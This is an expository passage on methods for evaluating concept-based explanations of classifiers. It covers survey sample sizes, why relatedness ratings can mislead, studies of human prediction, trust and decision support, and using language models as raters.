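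The pilot's estimates are uncertain. With 30 items, the true standard deviation among items could easily be a third larger than the estimate, and the survey would then need about 230 items with three raters each instead of 159. It is safer to plan for close to 230. The researcher should also allow for exclusions. Barua and colleagues excluded 35 of their 300 participants, and Bai and colleagues discarded 27 per cent of their responses. Even with 159 items, which need 477 judgments, a researcher who expects to lose a quarter has to collect 636.

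For designs that don't fit the formula, the researcher can draw many smaller samples from the pilot data and see how much the result varies. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* drew 1,000 random subsets of each size from its five-neuron pilot and compared the resulting scores with those from ImageNet's labels. Each rating of an image cost $0.004, and the budget was about $0.70 for each name for each neuron. The researchers chose two raters and 90 images, which cost $0.72 and had an expected error of about 16 per cent without SigLIP's estimates and 12 per cent with them.

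However, the pilot used neurons chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard". Vaguer names would probably cause more disagreement, so the errors in the main study may have been larger than the pilot suggested. A pilot should draw its items the same way as the main survey, including those likely to cause problems.

Before collecting the main data, the researcher should write down the number of items, the number of raters and the planned analysis. A researcher who may want to stop early should use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold to account for repeated looks at the results.

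## Whether relatedness scores show that people understand the model

Suppose a large and careful survey finds that a model's top concept names average 4.5 out of 5 for relatedness to their class names, give or take 0.1. It is tempting to conclude that the model is interpretable, in the sense that people who read its explanations understand why it makes its predictions. That follows only if several other things are true:

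- The score could have been low. If the method would have picked related names whatever the model had learned, a high score is no evidence about the model.
- A name that correctly describes what the model uses also looks related to the class.
- Each feature detects what its name describes.
- The few names that raters see account for most of the prediction.
- People can use the names to work out what the model will do, or to notice when it is wrong.

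### Names that could hardly score badly

The weights in Sammani and colleagues' model come from text similarity, and the concept scores also depend on text. Sammani and colleagues train a small network to translate an existing classifier's image features into the text encoder's space, using only the class names as training text. If the classifier is confident that a photograph shows a goldfish, the network learns to place that photograph closer to "an image of a goldfish" than to the other class names. The score for "fins" is then the cosine between the photograph's vector and the vector for "fins".

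Imagine that the network placed a photograph exactly on the vector u for "an image of a goldfish". If cⱼ is the text vector of concept j, that concept's contribution would be:

contribution = score × weight = cos(u, cⱼ) × cos(u, cⱼ) = cos(u, cⱼ)²

This formula uses nothing from the photograph, so every goldfish photograph would get the same list, headed by the words that the text encoder places closest to the class name, even if the fins were out of sight. Real photographs don't map exactly to that vector, because the network also has to reproduce the probability that the classifier gives every other class, so their lists can differ. But the closer a photograph comes to that vector, the more its list reflects the text encoder. Raters would approve of "fins" and "freshwater" for "goldfish", but they would probably see much the same names even if the classifier recognised goldfish by their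 glass bowls.

As a control, researchers can add to the survey the five words whose text vectors are closest to each class name, chosen without using an image classifier. If these words score as well as the model's concepts, the high ratings can't be attributed to the classifier.

Concept lists written by a language model have a similar problem. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) object that such lists assume someone already knows which concepts the classifier has learned. GPT-3 can describe a typical cliff, but it has no access to the classifier. Schrodi and colleagues instead extract concepts from the classifier's features and show each one as a set of image crops.

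Ratings can also change when the model doesn't. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using the same method but a different collection of photographs with labelled objects each time. For the class "hockey arena", one collection produced the concepts "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while the other produced "plaything" and "road". Raters would presumably score the first list far higher.

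### Accurate names that look wrong

In one of Sammani and colleagues' examples, the strongest concept for a photograph of a dumbbell is "lift arm on the side". They acknowledge that this isn't a dumbbell's main defining feature. They say most training photographs of dumbbells show an arm lifting one, so the classifier learned to associate the class with arms. If they are right, this may be the most useful name on the list, because users can learn from it that the model could miss a dumbbell lying on a rack.

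Raters who ask themselves whether the phrase describes a dumbbell would give it a low score, while those who count any connection, including what people do with dumbbells, would probably score it higher. But some accurate names would get low scores even if the question were broad. Suppose that most of a model's training photographs of cliffs came from one photographer, who signed them in the corner, and that the model learned to recognize cliffs by the signature. "Signature" would be an accurate and important concept name for "cliff", but nearly every rater would give it a 1. A method that left it out and listed "rocks" would score higher.

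The dumbbell example is weaker evidence of a bias than it first appears, though. A concept's contribution includes the similarity between its name and the class name, so the phrase may have ranked first partly because the text encoder associates "lift" and "arm" with weight training. The phrase is also ambiguous and may have been written to describe a machine. Sammani and colleagues took it from a ready-made list, and some garbage trucks, another ImageNet class, have a lift arm on the side for picking up bins.

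Ratings of a concept's name can't show whether the concept responds to the thing it names. A better test is to remove that thing from the photograph and see whether the concept's score falls. Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a photograph of a saw, and the score of the matching concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. The drop is direct evidence that the concept responds to the blade, though the remaining 0.25 might mean that it also responds to something else in the picture.

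### Related names for something else

A name can suit the class even when the feature behind it detects something else. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) used bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as black wings, to measure how often this happens. CLIP's scores for the attributes had an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a photograph with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

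A classifier can still do well with such poor concept scores. The table compares two of Panousis and Marcos's models, one using CLIP's scores and the other using detectors trained on the labelled attributes. Both use the same image encoder and choose from the same 312 names.

| | CLIP's scores | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified correctly | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| Active concepts per photograph | about 51 | about 12 |
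| Active concepts that match the labels | 14.8% | 52.7% |

The model with more accurate predictions had far less accurate concepts. In Panousis and Marcos's two example photographs, the birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would be right about 9 or 10 per cent of the time. The CLIP-based model was right only slightly more often. Its accuracy in identifying species apparently relies on leakage. Raters who saw only the names would have little chance of noticing such mismatches, but Yang and colleagues' groundability test can detect them.

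Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason to doubt concept names that seem related to the class. One method explained the class "bathroom" mainly with "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". They trained a simple detector for each concept and compared it with the scene classifier, using average precision adjusted for how common each class or concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "screen door" 9.6. They argue that if a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it is doubtful that it recognises bathrooms by first finding the toilet.

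The argument isn't conclusive, because several unreliable signs can together give a reliable prediction. A slightly lower score for "toilet" proves little, but the network is less likely to rely much on screen doors if it can barely detect them.

Even accurate names may cover only a small part of the prediction. Schrodi and colleagues counted how many concepts influenced the class scores for an average ImageNet photograph. In an earlier design called Label-free CBM, the number was 4,238, or 94 per cent of all the concepts available. Their own model used 42. Many of the 4,238 effects are probably tiny, and some concern only classes that the model didn't predict, but a rater who sees five names can't know how much the other 4,233 matter. Researchers could print the share of the total that the displayed names account for:

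share = sum of |wⱼcⱼ| for the displayed concepts ÷ sum of |wⱼcⱼ| for all concepts

Five names are a fair summary of a prediction if they account for 80 per cent of it, but if they account for 3 per cent, we can learn very little about the prediction from high ratings for those names.

### Relatedness as a screen

Someone who runs relatedness surveys could reply that they are meant to catch nonsense, and that they do so quickly because raters need only a few seconds per name and no photographs. If the top concept for "cliff" is "invoice", something is wrong with the name, the feature or the training data, and the researcher will want to find out which.

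Finding concept names that need checking is a good reason to run the survey, as long as researchers inspect low-rated concepts rather than automatically delete them. Suppose raters score 40 of a model's 500 top names below 2 on average. The researcher looks at the images that most activate those 40 concepts and finds that 30 have the wrong name and ten correspond to something odd that the model has learned, such as the photographer's signature. Renaming the 30 improves the explanations. Deleting the other ten would make the explanations look more sensible but hide what the model relies on.

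The screen doesn't separate the names that describe their features well from any that are like "toilet" or the mislabelled bird attributes, and the 460 names that pass may include both. Researchers have to give people a task to find out whether they can learn anything about the model from these names.

### Predicting the model's answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to predict which class a scene classifier would assign to a photograph. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups got explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth got ten example photographs for each class. Each participant judged ten photographs and chose from four classes, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

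In the concept groups, participants saw a photograph and marked each concept as present or absent. The page used their answers to calculate a score for each class, and the researchers counted the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts in the photograph that participants found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
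| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts had little or no advantage over examples. Each group had about 31 people and results varied widely, so a gap of 4.8 points could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy of the concept groups is more disappointing than it looks, because a participant who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. The researchers had selected photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's actual prediction, and the page did the calculations. Participants lost accuracy only when they disagreed with the labels about which objects were in the photograph. They could presumably see the connection between a bed and a bedroom, but might still miss a sconce on the wall or not know the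 word.

For the same reason, the study doesn't test whether people understood how the model combined the concepts. A stricter version would hide the calculated scores and count only participants' own guesses.

When participants saw the accuracy of each option and chose how many concepts they wanted, 82 per cent picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent picked 64. A survey in which people rate names one at a time can't show whether the list is too long to use.

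### Trust and accuracy

Panousis and Marcos asked 50 participants to judge whether a model had classified an image correctly. Each participant got 30 images, each with a list of the active concepts and their contributions, shown in green for those that supported the prediction and red for those that opposed it. Participants had to rely on the concepts alone and answered on a five-point scale from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT". The researchers converted the answers to numbers from −2 to 2 and called each model's average its trust score.

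They compared trust with a measure they call Clarity, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities between 0 and 1:

Clarity = 3 ÷ (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, precision is the share of active concepts that match the labels, and accuracy is the share of correct classifications. Their harmonic mean is low if any of them is low. The CLIP-based model in the earlier table scores only 0.32 because of its poor precision, while the model with trained detectors scores 0.69.

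Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. Its correlation with accuracy (−0.47) was not statistically significant. The published p-values are consistent with a comparison of eight models, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

People trusted models more when their concepts matched the images, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they understood the models. The trust score measures how often participants thought a model was right, so trusting its mistakes raises the score as much as trusting its correct predictions. If the negative correlation between trust and accuracy is real, people put more trust in less accurate models.

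Panousis and Marcos argue that with low-Clarity models, users can't reliably judge whether a prediction is correct. Average trust can't confirm this, but researchers could check it with the same answers by subtracting the average rating of each model's wrong predictions from the average rating of its correct ones. A difference near zero would mean the concepts didn't help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, however much they trusted the model.

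### Decisions with a model's help

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether concepts help people make better decisions, one with 12 people who had expertise in dermatology and another with 104 people who played blackjack. In both, a concept bottleneck model gave advice. Some participants could intervene by moving a slider to change a concept's score and see how the prediction changed.

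The blackjack players formed eight groups of 13, four with an accurate model and four with a less accurate one. In each set of four, one group saw only the model's suggested move. A second also saw the concepts, which were facts about the game such as the total value of the player's cards. The third and fourth could also use sliders, and the fourth also saw maps of the relevant image regions.

Players who saw concepts agreed with the model more often than those who saw only its suggestion (p = 0.036). They also made the correct move more often (p = 0.042). With the accurate model, they did so in 91.0 per cent of cases, compared with 84.6 per cent for players who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double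 them, so neither result is strong.

Sliders didn't produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.27). Players who used them agreed with the model more, but Furby and colleagues warn that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Their measure of agreement also favours slider users. It counts a match with either the model's original prediction or one that appeared after a change, so a player who produced several predictions had several chances to match.

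The dermatology study suggests the opposite about agreement. For diagnoses where participants left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with 81.8 per cent of the model's predictions, although only 70 per cent were right. Where they changed a concept, they agreed with 65.6 per cent of the original predictions. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. However, participants chose when to make changes and may have done so when they already doubted the prediction. Accuracy was almost the same for participants who changed a concept at least once and those who never did, at 78.6 and 78.0 per cent.

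Participants' changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but the model's predictions usually didn't improve, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the participants gave weight to different concepts. Participants understood the concept names well enough to correct the scores, but they didn't understand how the model used the concepts.

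A larger study by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, addresses some weaknesses of this one. They point out that the earlier groups were small, that blackjack is an unusual task for such models, and that sliders make little sense for concepts that are either present or absent. Their two experiments included 705 people after exclusions. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 identified photographs of two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

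Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support.

| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and six concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who were shown concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a model at all. Accepting every prediction would have scored 80 per cent.

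Concepts did help with some of the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). A relatedness rating can't show whether people use the concepts to reject a wrong answer, as these participants did.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow task, leaving them out raised that group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for prediction only (p = 0.049). But that comparison is no longer randomised, because it removes the less active people from one group and keeps them in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, since the same exclusion made no difference with emails. They had already excluded 38 per cent of participants in the sparrow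 experiment, mostly for failing attention checks or leaving the page too often.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actively use them. A relatedness survey would probably favour the email concepts over the sparrow concepts, although the sparrow concepts seem at least as helpful. Most people could rate "time pressure" as closely related to fraudulent email, but whether a particular email applies time pressure is partly a matter of opinion. Anyone can look for a "striped chest", even though few people could say whether it goes with the Savannah sparrow. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison only suggests that relatedness and helpfulness scores can diverge.

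### Automatic scores and language models as raters

Task-based studies are expensive, and even relatedness surveys take time, so researchers may want to replace the raters with software. The simplest substitute is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the concept name and the class name. This measure is circular for Sammani and colleagues' model, and it can repeat a text encoder's mistakes, such as linking "drake" to "rihanna".

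For other models, similarity scores could work as a rough filter, but they are likely to be least reliable among a model's top concepts. Suppose they have a correlation of r with human ratings across a mixture of good names and random words, and that the similarity scores of the top concepts have only a fraction u of the spread. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the top concepts is:

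r(top) = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.47. A score that easily separates "rocks" from "invoice" may therefore be poor at separating "rocks" from "canyon". The Guide Labs raters gave lower ratings to distractors with similar text vectors, so they noticed differences that a similarity score would partly miss.

A language model used as a rater can receive a definition of the class and follow instructions, such as to count what a cliff is made of as related, but it may still favour names that a similar model wrote. To check for this, researchers should compare its ratings with people's separately for software-written and human-written names, because a high overall correlation could hide a tendency to overrate only the software's names.

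Language models can also take the place of participants in prediction tasks. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used GPT-4o-mini to test concept-based explanations of text classifiers, including some for film reviews. They measured simulatability, which is how often someone who has seen the explanations can predict the classifier's output. Their full procedure has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
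2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations.

The last phase leaves out explanations because they could give away the answer. If the concepts for a new review all count towards "positive", anyone can guess the prediction without knowing how the classifier works.

The language model can also guess many of the classifier's predictions by judging the reviews itself. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, the language model is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 86 per cent of reviews without any explanation. If explanations raise agreement to 89 per cent, they add three percentage points. Poché and colleagues include versions without explanations, so they can measure this difference.

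Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7, which no study with people could match. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Schrodi and colleagues also use to extract concepts, came out best overall, and different language models ranked the methods consistently. But agreement between language models doesn't show that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they believe nobody had previously tested simulatability with concept-based explanations, so that evidence presumably concerns other kinds of explanation. They write that language models "do not replace studies with real humans" and use them to decide which human studies are worth the money.

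A language model's ratings might well differ from people's understanding when the list of concepts is long. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew from 8 to 32. A language model can read 32 names without getting tired or impatient, so it could rate a long explanation as useful when most people would struggle with it.

Researchers who want both scale and human judgment can have a language model rate every name and people rate a random sample, then correct the average:

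corrected average = language model's average for all names + average of (human rating − language model's rating) in the sample

Suppose a language model rates 2,000 names, with an average of 4.3. People rate 200 of the same names, and their ratings average 0.45 lower than the model's for those names, so the corrected average is 3.85. If the standard deviation across names is 1.0 for the human ratings and 0.7 for the differences between human and model ratings, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the average of the 200 human ratings alone. If the differences vary as much as the human ratings do, the model's ratings don't make the estimate more precise, and the researcher can just report the human average.
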